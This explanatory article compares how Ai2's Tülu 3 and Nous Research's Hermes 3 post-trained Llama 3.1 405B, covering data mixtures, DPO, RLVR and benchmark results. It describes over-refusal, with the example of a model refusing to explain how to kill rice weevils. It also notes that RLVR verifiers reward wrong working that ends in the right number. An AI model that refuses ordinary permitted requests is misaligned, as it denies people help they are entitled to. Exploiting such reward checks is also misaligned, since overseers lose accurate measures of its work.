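# Retraining Llama 3.1 405B outside Meta: the Tülu 3 and Hermes 3 recipes

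## The base model, the two projects and the stages of post-training

Llama 3.1 405B is a large language model that Meta released on 23 July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, the values adjusted during training. Meta published these values, called weights, so anyone who accepted its licence could download the model, run it and train it further. Two outside groups each trained it into an assistant and described how. Nous Research, a company, published Hermes 3 in August 2024. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, published Tülu 3 405B on 30 January 2025, after smaller versions in November 2024. Both groups started from the same weights, so the differences between their assistants come from what each group did afterwards.

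### What Meta released

Meta released Llama 3.1 in three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and each size came as a base model and an Instruct model. The base model comes from pre-training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) describes a pre-training run in which the model learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over 15.6 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B Instruct is the same network after post-training, which the team defines as all training outside pre-training. Here, that meant training the model to behave as an assistant.

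The base model was the expensive part to train. Meta reports on its *Llama 3.1 8B* download page, which gives figures for all three sizes, that training the 405B model took 30.84 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). Very few organisations could have paid for that. With the base weights available, an outside group didn't have to, and could start where Meta had started training its own assistant.

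Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) called the 405B model "the first frontier-level open source AI model". Willison, in a blog post of the same title, agreed that it was frontier-level because benchmarks put it in a class with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic. By June 2026 it ranked about 160th on Text Arena, where users vote between pairs of anonymous answers, according to ApX, a site that collects model rankings. "Open weights" is a safer description than "open source" because, as the European Open Source AI Index points out, the Open Source Initiative, which keeps the usual definition of open source, does not recognise Meta's bespoke licence.

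In Meta's own tests, the base model scored 85.2% and Instruct 87.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, with five solved examples in each prompt. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version on which the models wrote out their reasoning, they scored 61.6% and 73.3%. The scoring rules for the two models differed slightly, so the two-point gap on MMLU is weak evidence of improvement. Still, the scores suggest that most of the factual knowledge was already in the base model, and that post-training did more to help the model use it.

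### What the licence allowed

The Llama 3.1 Community License lets people copy, modify and build on the model free of charge, with conditions. Anyone who distributes a derived model must display the words "Built with Llama" and start the model's name with "Llama", so Ai2's files are named Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-405B. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users at the release date needed separate permission from Meta. Every user also accepts a policy that prohibits many uses, including weapons development, malware and fraud. Neither the policy nor the licence requires a derived model to refuse any request, so Nous was free to build one that would seldom refuse.

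Mitchell (2024), in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, found that Meta had dropped a clause of the April 2024 Llama 3 licence from the Llama 3.1 licence. The clause had forbidden people to use the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model, except Llama 3 itself and its derivatives. Meta states in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that, from Llama 3.1 onwards, developers may train other models on Llama's outputs if they attribute them properly.

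Outsiders could already fine-tune Llama before this license change, so neither project needed it for permission to train. It mattered because it affected how others could use the data the projects released. Ai2's preference data, for example, include answers generated by its own Llama-based models. The new license lets anyone use such answers to train a model from another family, which the old one prohibited, but a model trained on them and then distributed must have a name that begins with "Llama".

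### One question through all the stages

An ordinary question might be, "A recipe for four people uses 300 grams of rice. How much do I need for ten?" The answer is 750 grams.

A base model treats the question as the opening of a document and continues it. It may produce the answer, but it may equally produce a second exercise, about flour, because such questions often appear in school worksheets. Both continuations fit the text it was trained on. In *Hermes 3 Technical Report*, Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024) call the range of such models fascinating and add that the average user often finds them hard to control.

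The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The trainers pair the question with a finished answer, such as "75 grams per person, so 750 grams for ten", and adjust the weights to make each token of that answer more probable after the question. Nous calculated the adjustments from the answer's tokens only, so the model was not trained to predict the question. A single example changes the model little, but Ai2 used 939,344 prompts at this stage, and after that many the model also answers new questions in the manner of the examples. Each example in SFT shows one good answer but does not show which other answers would be worse.

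For preference training, the trainers need two answers to the rice question and a label for the better one. Both answers might give 750 grams, but one shows the division in a single line and the other hides it in three paragraphs on cooking rice. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Meta, Ai2 and Nous all used, makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then trains the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI credited this method with much of the success of the first ChatGPT.

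In reinforcement learning, unlike in both earlier stages, the model being trained, called the policy, writes the answers it is trained on. In Ai2's version, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program judges these answers instead of a reward model. It gives a reward only if the policy's final answer is 750, and training then makes rewarded answers more likely. Nobody has to write a model solution or rank two attempts, since the correct number is enough. But the method only suits a narrow range of tasks, because a program can't mark, for example, a letter of condolence as correct. Ai2 used it only for mathematics and for instructions that a program can check, such as a demand for exactly three paragraphs.

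Meta did not use this last stage. The Llama Team ran several rounds of SFT and DPO, using the improved model from one round to write data for the next, and avoided more complex reinforcement learning algorithms because, in its view, they tend to be less stable and harder to scale. The team did check code automatically, however. Training the 405B model on its own code did not help and could even make it worse, so the team ran the generated programs against tests, sent the errors back to the model for correction, and kept only the dialogues that passed, about a million in all. It used these dialogues as SFT examples, whereas RLVR uses the result of such a check directly as the reward.

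### Refusal and over-refusal

Post-training also determines which requests a model refuses. Most developers want a model to refuse when someone asks how much rat poison dinner guests would fail to taste in a rice dish. But a model might also refuse to explain how to kill the weevils in a bag of rice, perhaps because the word "kill" resembles the wording of harmful requests. This kind of refusal helps nobody and is called an over-refusal.

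The rice examples show why the two are hard to separate in training. Developers teach refusal the same way they teach other behavior, with SFT examples in which the answer declines or preference pairs in which the declining answer is preferred. A model trained on many of these may learn to refuse based on the wording of harmful questions as well as their substance. Meta added its safety measures to Llama 3.1 at this stage and published results for them.

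### Why post-training was so poorly documented

By late 2024, outsiders could read a good deal about these stages but still could not repeat them. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Ai2's project, describes the data and recipes for post-training as both the most important part and "the portion with the least transparency". As evidence, it reports that on 20 November 2024 none of the top 50 models in the ranking by user votes then called Chatbot Arena had released its post-training data.

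The count comes from Ai2, whose paper also offers the remedy, and it covers only data. Meta's paper describes the rounds, the filters and the share of each kind of example (52.66% general English, 14.89% code, and so on), but Llama 3.1 would still fail the test because Meta did not release the examples themselves. Meta did not release its pre-training data either, but the two gaps had very different consequences for a group outside Meta. Such a group could skip pre-training by starting from the base weights, whereas the Instruct weights gave it a finished assistant but no way to rebuild one with different choices.

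Money and staff are part of the explanation. In the launch essay *Tülu 3: The next era in open post-training* (2024), Lambert puts Meta's post-training team at about 200 people and says open groups could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. Most open projects had been reusing one preference dataset, UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 examples. Legal doubts also played a role. Ai2 excluded ShareGPT, a popular collection of chatbot conversations, because the people who posted them had never agreed to their use in training. Developers that publish only weights mostly avoid such questions, which can be raised about any part of a published dataset. Commercial rivalry is presumably the larger reason, though companies had little incentive to say so in their technical reports.

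### Two aims

Ai2 set out to fill this gap with a recipe that others could reproduce from end to end, using public data, code and tests, and it aimed to beat Meta's Instruct models. Lambert and colleagues developed the recipe on the 8B and 70B models. They curated the prompts, then ran SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. The 405B version followed two months later. Its main purpose, according to Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025), was to stress-test RLVR and Ai2's training infrastructure at that size. Tülu 3 405B therefore largely reuses choices that Ai2 had made on smaller models, which limits how much its results can show about the best way to train a large one.

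Nous Research says its mission is to advance "human rights and freedoms" through open language models, and it supports "their unrestricted availability and use". In its launch post for Hermes 3, the company complains that many closed models refuse simple questions and impose an authority's morality on the user. It advertised its own model as "unlocked, uncensored and highly steerable". Deployers steer the model largely through the system prompt, the standing instructions they place before the conversation. The technical report gives the example "Respond to all requests in pirate speak". Teknium and colleagues trained Hermes 3 to follow such instructions "exactly and neutrally", and filtered refusals out of the training data. They argue that a language model has very little direct agency, and that guardrails therefore belong in the systems people build around it.

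Ai2 counted refusing harmful requests among the skills to train and measure, along with mathematics and coding, while Nous treated refusals in its data as a flaw to remove, like badly formatted answers and empty turns.

Their methods also diverged, earlier than the published recipes suggest. Nous began collecting data in March 2024, four months before Meta released the 405B weights, and planned to use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by DPO. DPO brought only negligible gains on the larger models, so Nous kept their SFT versions. Hermes 3 405B was therefore trained with SFT alone, while Tülu 3 405B went through all three training stages.

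## Training on example answers and on preferences

Since Hermes 3 405B had no training beyond SFT, its example answers account for nearly everything that separates it from the base model.

### The two sets of examples

The Hermes 3 dataset contains about 390 million tokens, roughly one forty-thousandth of what Meta used in pre-training. Some 270 million of them (69%) belong to answers and the rest to prompts. Teknium and colleagues sort the data into eight categories:

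| Category | Tokens (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 236 | 60.6% |
| Domain expert | 50 | 12.8% |
| Mathematics | 26 | 6.7% |
| Roleplaying | 24 | 6.1% |
| Coding | 18 | 4.5% |
| Tool use, agents and retrieval | 17 | 4.3% |
| Content generation | 12 | 3.0% |
| Steering and alignment | 10 | 2.5% |

The general instructions are mostly everyday questions, and many come from existing datasets. Nous thought these too arbitrary to be enough, so it generated more data in areas where earlier Hermes models had been weak, such as code, mathematics and roleplay. It drew on Evol-Instruct, in which a language model rewrites simple instructions into harder ones. It then filtered the whole collection for length, refusals and formatting, and prioritized conversations from the strongest models.

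Nous Research's website describes the answers used to train Hermes 3 as "primarily synthetically generated", meaning that language models wrote most of them, but Nous did not name those models. The download page, Nous Research's *Hermes 3*, has the tags "gpt4" and "distillation". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so OpenAI's GPT-4 probably wrote some of the answers, but its share is not public.

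Ai2 was more forthcoming. In *Tülu 3* (2024), Lambert and colleagues name every source and give the number of prompts from each. Grouped by skill, the 939,344 prompts look like this:

| Skill | Prompts | Share | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,252 | 35.6% | Ai2's own synthetic problems, NuminaMath-TIR, OpenMathInstruct 2 |
| Coding | 142,275 | 15.1% | Evol CodeAlpaca, Ai2's own synthetic problems |
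| General chat | 116,872 | 12.4% | WildChat, No Robots, OpenAssistant |
| Safety | 110,983 | 11.8% | WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix, CoCoNot |
| Knowledge recall | 104,982 | 11.2% | FLAN v2, SciRIFF, TableGPT |
| Languages other than English | 100,000 | 10.6% | Aya |
| Precise instructions | 29,980 | 3.2% | Ai2's own synthetic instructions |

Ai2's and Nous's mixtures have very different emphases, although shares of prompts and shares of tokens aren't strictly comparable, since a proof takes more tokens than a greeting. Mathematics and coding make up half of Ai2's prompts but only 11% of Nous's tokens. Nous devoted 6% of its tokens to roleplaying, which has no category of its own in Ai2's mixture.

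Ai2 chose these proportions by experiment. For each skill, it first built a separate mixture and trained a model on it, ignoring other skills, to estimate how high the score could go. It then merged the mixtures, trained a model on the result, and added or removed datasets where a skill lagged.

Ai2 usually kept a prompt's existing answer if a person or a strong model had written it. For example, it took 100,000 GPT-4 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and OpenAI's models. GPT-4o wrote answers for many prompts that had no answer or only a weak one, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote solutions to programming problems. Ai2's staff wrote a few answers by hand, including some to questions about the model's identity. Neither project used Meta's post-training data, but both relied on large commercial laboratories, whose models wrote a good part of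 the examples.

### Writing new prompts with personas

Ai2 had GPT-4o write many of the mathematics and coding problems as well as their answers. A language model that receives the same request for a maths problem thousands of times will produce many near-copies of a few problems, so Ai2 included a different persona, a short description of an imagined person, in each request. It took about 250,000 personas from a public collection called Persona Hub. For instance, a canteen cook might lead to a problem about scaling up a rice recipe, and a geologist to one about the thickness of rock layers.

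GPT-4o then solved the mathematics problems step by step, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the programs. Ai2 used the same approach for instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. In total, Ai2 generated about 285,000 prompts with personas, or 30% of the dataset.

To measure the effect of these prompts, Lambert and colleagues retrained the 8B model without them. Its scores fell on two mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K and MATH), on a programming benchmark (HumanEval) and on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions. The prompts helped on these tests, but Ai2 had designed them with the tests in mind, and the instruction prompts used IFEval's own list of constraint types. When Ai2 built a second test, IFEval-OOD, from constraints outside that list, its 8B and 70B models scored far lower than on IFEval. Other developers' models also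 dropped sharply, so Ai2 was not the only developer preparing for the standard test.

### Keeping test questions out of the training data

Public training datasets often contain questions copied from benchmarks, and a model that has trained on a question may simply remember the answer. Ai2 looked for copies by checking whether test questions and training prompts shared any 8-grams (eight consecutive tokens). It counted a test question and a prompt as a match if shared 8-grams covered more than half of the question's tokens.

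For example, the rice question from the previous section has 17 words, each counted here as one token: "A recipe for four people uses 300 grams of rice. How much do I need for ten?" Suppose a training prompt differs only in saying 450 grams. The six words before the number are too few to form an 8-gram, but the ten words after it form three overlapping ones. Ten of 17 words is 59%, so the prompt counts as a match. If the training prompt also has flour in place of rice, no run of eight shared words is left, so it doesn't count as a match.

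Lambert and colleagues also tried embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. Embeddings can in principle detect paraphrases, but the team struggled to distinguish paraphrases from different questions on similar topics. They kept the 8-gram method, which still caught many problems that differed only in their numbers.

Ai2 treated a dataset as contaminated if it matched more than 2% of the questions in any benchmark. It dropped some of these datasets and removed only the matching items from others, such as the HumanEval matches in Evol CodeAlpaca and the MATH matches in NuminaMath-TIR. This could not remove test questions that Meta's pre-training data may have contained, but that matters less when comparing Hermes, Tülu and Instruct, because all three inherited the same pre-training. Teknium and colleagues mention no search for test questions among their filters. Hermes's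 fine-tuning data may contain none, but readers can't be as sure of that as they can with Tülu's.

### How the two groups trained on the answers

For each example, SFT adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from its target:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{answer}} \log p(y_t \mid \text{everything before } y_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p$ is the probability the model gives it. The sum includes only the answer's tokens. Nous excluded the prompt tokens by giving each one a special label that the training software ignores. It also excluded the output of tools, such as a search result returned mid-conversation, presumably so that the model would learn to call a tool and use the result without learning to make the result up.

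Nous trained its 405B model for four epochs (complete passes through the data) at a peak learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, of 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. Ai2 trained its own for two epochs at 2 × 10⁻⁶. Nous had chosen 7 × 10⁻⁶ by training 8B models at different rates, then found that half that rate worked better at 405B. Ai2 also used a lower rate for its 70B and 405B models than for its 8B model.

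Between the first and fourth epochs, the IFEval score of Nous's 70B model rose from 76.5 to 86.6, but its average on seven older tests of common sense and science fell from 76.9 to 73.6. Nous saved each model after every epoch and kept the version with the best combined benchmark results, which came from the third epoch at 70B and the fourth at 405B. Several of the benchmarks Nous used for this choice also appear in its final results, which slightly favours Hermes because a version can score best partly by luck.

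Ai2's models came out worse than models it had trained with other software, and Lambert and colleagues traced much of the gap to how the loss was averaged. When a batch of examples is too large for memory, the software processes it in pieces. Suppose one piece holds an answer of 100 tokens and another holds an answer of 1,000. If the software averages the loss within each piece and then averages the two results, each token in the short answer counts ten times as much as a token in the long one. Ai2 switched to summing the loss over all tokens, which gives them equal weight.

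### The DPO formula

DPO trains on a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. It compares the policy $\pi_\theta$ with the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from the end of SFT. The loss for one pair is:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

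Each fraction divides an answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference. Its logarithm, the log-ratio, is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference, called the margin, into a number between 0 and 1. A larger margin means a smaller loss.

The formula comes from the older method, which trains the policy to maximise a reward model's score minus a KL penalty. The penalty grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the reference, and $\beta$ sets its size. For any reward $r$, the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r/\beta}$. Solving for $r$ shows that the reward equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so this term cancels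 and the margin is the difference between their rewards. DPO can therefore train the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

An answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so long answers can build up large values from small changes. This is a problem if the chosen answers tend to be long, because the model may learn that length itself is good. Ai2 used a variant that divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer, written $|y|$:

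$$L_{\text{norm}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

If a chosen answer of 200 tokens has a log-ratio of +4 and a rejected answer of 100 tokens has a log-ratio of −2, the policy is about 55 times as likely as the reference to write the chosen answer and about a seventh as likely to write the rejected one. Dividing each log-ratio by the answer's length gives only +0.02 and −0.02 per token. With Ai2's setting of $\beta = 5$, the margin is 5 × (0.02 + 0.02) = 0.2 and the loss is about 0.60. Before training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is about 0.69, so the policy has made only modest progress on this pair.

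Ordinary DPO ignores the lengths. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, its margin for the same pair would be 0.1 × (4 + 2) = 0.6, with a loss of about 0.44. It gives every token in both answers equal weight in the gradient, so the longer answer gets more weight in total. Ai2's variant gives each token in the 100-token answer twice the weight of a token in the 200-token answer, so both answers get the same total weight.

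Both versions depend only on the difference between the answers' log-ratios. If the log-ratios were −2 for the chosen answer and −5 for the rejected one, Ai2's formula would again give a margin of 0.2, even though the chosen answer had become less likely than before. DPO therefore trains the model to favor the chosen answer over the rejected one, but does not guarantee that the chosen answer becomes more likely.

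Ai2 chose length-normalised DPO after trials on an early 8B model with the UltraFeedback preference data. It did better than ordinary DPO, SimPO (a related method that needs no reference model) and PPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm). The result depended on the settings, and some versions of every method scored below the SFT model they had started from.

### How Ai2 made its preference pairs

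All the preference labels in this pipeline came from GPT-4o rather than people. For each prompt, Ai2 collected four answers from a pool of 22 models of varying size and quality, including GPT-4o and open models from the Gemma and Qwen families. It also added answers from Tülu's own SFT model. GPT-4o then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. Ai2 used the answer with the highest average as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages.

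The answers from Tülu's own SFT model are on-policy data. They matter because other models may make mistakes that Tülu wouldn't. Suppose a weak model in the pool answers the rice question with 3,000 grams. If Tülu would almost never write this, training against it teaches the model very little. But if Tülu tends to write three paragraphs about cooking before giving the correct 750 grams, a pair that rejects one of its own long-winded answers addresses that fault. In Ai2's tests at 8B, adding on-policy data gave a better average score than using only answers from other models.

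Other experiments at 8B varied the amount of data. Adding new prompts improved the models, but adding more pairs of answers to the same prompts did not. Prompts that the model had not seen during SFT worked slightly better than reused ones, and Ai2 combined both in the end. The final mixtures contained a few hundred thousand pairs, several times as many as UltraFeedback.

The choice of judge made little difference. Lambert and colleagues had several models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 405B, label the same answers, and the models trained on these labels scored within about a point of one another. This suggests that an open judge could have replaced GPT-4o with little loss in performance. It doesn't show that the judges were right, since they may all be biased toward the same style.

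### Why Nous stopped after SFT

Nous also tried DPO and found small gains on most tests for its 8B model. The model's score rose from 56.4 to 58.7 on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and from 66.2 to 66.7 on IFEval, but fell from 44.6 to 43.0 on a set of reasoning tasks. Nous judged the gains negligible for its larger models and gives no figures for them.

Ai2 appears to have found the opposite. The scores below come from its download page, *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-405B*. Ai2 ran all the tests, including those on Meta's and Nous's models.

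| Benchmark | Tülu after SFT | Tülu after DPO | Tülu final | Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | Hermes 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 84.4 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 84.9 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 54.2 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.6 | 87.1 | 87.7 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 | 66.6 | 58.4 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 | 95.4 | 92.7 |
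| HumanEval (short programs) | 95.7 | 97.2 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval+ (stricter checks) | 93.3 | 93.9 | 92.9 | 90.3 | 86.9 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 88.4 | 81.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 | 38.5 | 30.2 |
| Average | 76.3 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 74.4 |

DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 30.4 to 49.8, by far the largest change in the table. In this test, a GPT-4 model compares the tested model's answers to 805 requests with answers from GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins, corrected for answer length. DPO raised the average on the other eight benchmarks by only 0.6 points, partly because the MATH score fell. If Ai2 had looked only at these eight, it might well have called this gain negligible too.

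The choice of benchmarks therefore explains much of the disagreement. Nous reported its DPO results on tests that nearly all have fixed answers or rules a program can check. The exception is MT-Bench, in which a model grades conversations out of ten. The 8B model scored 8.18 before DPO and 8.27 after it, but with scores already so near the maximum, a real improvement could be hard to detect. Ai2's AlpacaEval scores rose by about 20 points after DPO at all three model sizes. Hermes scored 30.2 on AlpacaEval, almost exactly what Tülu scored before DPO.

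A gain on AlpacaEval 2 doesn't necessarily mean a better assistant, because GPT-4o chose the preferred answers in training and a closely related model judged the test. Tülu probably learned both to give clearer, more complete answers and to give the kind of answers GPT-4 models like, but the scores don't show how much each contributed to the gain.

The preference data may also partly explain the small gain. Ai2's experiments suggest that it helps to use many varied prompts and to include answers from the model itself. Teknium and colleagues do not give the source or size of their preference data, or say which models wrote the answers. The only clue to the size of the data is the learning rate warmup, which lasted nine steps in DPO and 300 in SFT and hints at a short DPO run. Too little data could account for a small gain, but it explains less well why the gain shrank with model size, unless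 the larger models had already learned from SFT whatever the pairs could teach.

Another difference is that Nous did not adjust all the weights during DPO. It used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter changes a weight matrix $W$ to:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

$A$ and $B$ are thin matrices, and the rank $r$ is the dimension they share. Nous set $r = 32$ and $\alpha = 16$. For a square matrix with 16,384 rows, the width of Llama 3.1 405B, the adapter has about one million values to train instead of 268 million. The adapter also saves memory in DPO, because the reference model is the same network with the adapter switched off.

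Such a small adapter can make only limited changes, which could have limited the larger models' gains, though the same settings did produce gains at 8B. Nous published no DPO run that trained all the weights, and Ai2 published no 405B run with an adapter, so nobody can say how much LoRA mattered. The benchmarks are the best-supported explanation because Ai2's figures show how much the conclusion depends on a single test. The data and the adapter remain plausible contributors.

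### Scores against Meta's Instruct model

In Ai2's tests, the final Tülu model averaged 80.0 over the nine benchmarks, ahead of Instruct at 78.1. It did better on PopQA, BigBenchHard, HumanEval+ and AlpacaEval 2, worse on MMLU and IFEval, and about the same on the rest. Most of the lead comes from AlpacaEval 2. Without it, the averages are 83.6 and 83.1, close enough that a different choice of tests could reverse the order.

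Sampling error could also explain some of the individual gaps. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so each model's score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, and even Tülu's 2.4-point loss is uncertain. Its 0.7-point lead on MATH is even weaker evidence. Ai2 developed its recipe on these benchmarks, which gave it an advantage over Nous and possibly over Meta. It checked its 8B and 70B models on a second set of tests that it had not used during development, but published no such results for the 405B model.

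Hermes trailed Instruct by an average of 3.7 points in Ai2's table. Comparing Hermes with Tülu after SFT is a fairer way to judge the two datasets, since neither model had then gone through any later stage. Tülu led by 1.9 points, and over four fifths of that lead came from MATH and the two programming tests. The data mixture is the most likely cause, since mathematics and code made up half of Tülu's data and a ninth of Hermes's. This is not certain, because training length, learning rate and the sources of the answers also differed.

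Nous's own tests were kinder to Hermes. Teknium and colleagues compared it with Instruct on 17 benchmarks, and it won nine. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Hermes 3 405B | Llama 3.1 405B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| AGIEval (admission and aptitude exams) | 61.8 | 58.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 69.5 | 66.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 44.8 | 42.7 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 90.2 | 88.3 |
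| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65.6 | 64.8 |
| MMLU | 85.0 | 86.1 |
| IFEval (strict scoring) | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| MATH, hardest level only | 30.9 | 36.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | 54.1 | 63.5 |

Nous Research described Hermes as "competitive, if not superior" to the Instruct models in general capabilities. Hermes won nine of 17 comparisons, which supports "competitive", but its losses were larger than its wins. It never won by more than 3.5 points, and it lost by 5.1 points on the hardest MATH problems and by 9.4 on MMLU-Pro. Many of its wins came on older multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. Someone who wanted a model for difficult technical questions had good reason to prefer Instruct.

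Nous ran its 405B tests in FP8, which stores each number in 8 bits instead of the original 16. This halves the memory a model needs, but the rounding can change some answers. Teknium and colleagues say they used FP8 for "the 405B models" in general, so they probably tested Instruct that way too. If so, the rounding would not obviously favour either model, but it adds some doubt to gaps of a point or less.

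It is also unlikely to explain why Instruct scored so much lower on MMLU-Pro here than the 73.3 Meta reported. The test format is a more likely reason. Meta let the model write out its reasoning, while the public leaderboard version that Nous used has the model pick an option directly. Lambert questioned the comparison soon after the release, in Interconnects' *On Nous Hermes 3 and classifying a "frontier model"*. He suggested that a missing prompt format or system prompt might explain why others measured lower scores for Hermes than Nous had, but he found no explanation for the low Llama 3.1 scores. He also declined to call Hermes a frontier model. Lambert worked on the rival project at Ai2, but Ai2's later tests partly supported his doubts. Nous had put Hermes 2.2 points behind Instruct on IFEval, while Ai2 measured a gap of 6.5 points.

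## How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works

After DPO, Tülu 3 405B had one more training stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Ai2 collected all the answers for SFT and DPO before training began, but during RLVR the model keeps writing new ones, which a program grades.

### One round of training

A round starts with a prompt, such as the question about how much rice ten people need. The policy writes an answer by drawing each token at random from its probabilities, so it may answer the same prompt differently next time. Suppose it writes, "Each person needs 75 grams, so ten people need 750." The program extracts the last number, 750, and compares it with the stored solution. They match, so the answer gets a reward of 10, whereas an answer ending in 800 would get 0.

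A model normally finishes an answer by producing a special end token. If the policy hits the length limit without producing one, Ai2 deducts 10 from the reward. Without this deduction, an unfinished answer would score no lower than a wrong one, and training would not discourage the policy from rambling on problems it can't solve.

The training software then adjusts the weights, raising the probability of tokens from answers that scored better than expected and lowering it for tokens from answers that scored worse. The updated policy generates the answers for the next round.

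This only works if the policy sometimes gets a prompt right. If every attempt earns 0, the rewards don't show which attempts were better. *VerIF* (2025) reports that on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, the SFT version of Tülu 3 scored over 20% higher when it needed only one success in 64 attempts at each prompt than when it had a single attempt. This gap is a rough measure of the room for improvement. Some of the extra successes were surely luck, but the model could already write many correct answers that it usually missed, and reinforcement learning can make such answers more frequent.

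### The three verifiers

Ai2 calls the marking programs verifiers, and *Tülu 3* describes three of them:

| Source of the prompts | Number of prompts | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K training set (school word problems) | 7,473 | Whether the last number matches the solution |
| MATH training set (competition problems) | 7,500 | Whether the final expression matches the solution |
| Instructions with formatting constraints | 14,973 | Whether the answer meets the constraint |

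That makes 29,946 prompts, about 3% of the number Ai2 used for SFT. Half are mathematics problems and half are formatting tasks.

The GSM8K verifier checks only the last number in a response, so it can reject a correct answer. If the answer is 750, "You need 750 grams to feed all 10" receives no reward because its last number is 10. The policy therefore learns to put the result last as well as to calculate it, though Tülu had presumably picked up most of that habit in the earlier stages. A MATH solution may be a fraction or a formula, so the MATH verifier tries several ways of finding the final answer in the text. Neither verifier checks the working, so a faulty derivation that happens to end in 750 receives the full reward of 10.

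For the third set, Ai2 took ordinary instructions from the training data of its previous model, Tülu 2, and attached constraints from IFEval's list, such as writing only in lower case. Each type of constraint has its own small function that checks only whether the answer meets that constraint. If the rice question came with the lower-case constraint, "i like rice" would get a reward of 10.

### The objective

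RLVR trains the policy to maximise the average reward minus a KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[v(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is an answer written by the policy $\pi_\theta$. The verifier's reward is $v(x,y)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and answers. Ai2 set the reward for a correct answer, $\alpha$, to 10. The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage. KL measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ that also appears in DPO. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. The deduction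 for endless answers applies in addition to this formula.

Apart from $v$, this is the objective from which the DPO formula comes. Ai2 replaced the reward model's score with the verifier's verdict.

The 405B model's MATH accuracy, which rose from 59.9% to 67.3% during this stage, can serve as an example. At the start, the policy and the reference are identical, so KL is zero and the objective is 10 × 0.599 = 5.99. If $\beta = 0.05$ and KL has reached 5 by the end, the objective is then 10 × 0.673 − 0.05 × 5 = 6.48.

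At a KL of 5, the policy typically gives its answers about 150 times the probability that the reference model gives them. Over an answer of 300 tokens, that is an average increase of less than 2% per token. The penalty would cancel the whole gain in accuracy only at a KL of 14.8, or at a KL of 74 with $\beta = 0.01$.

### How PPO updates the policy

The objective defines a good policy but doesn't specify which weights to change after an answer. To determine this, Ai2 used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes in detail.

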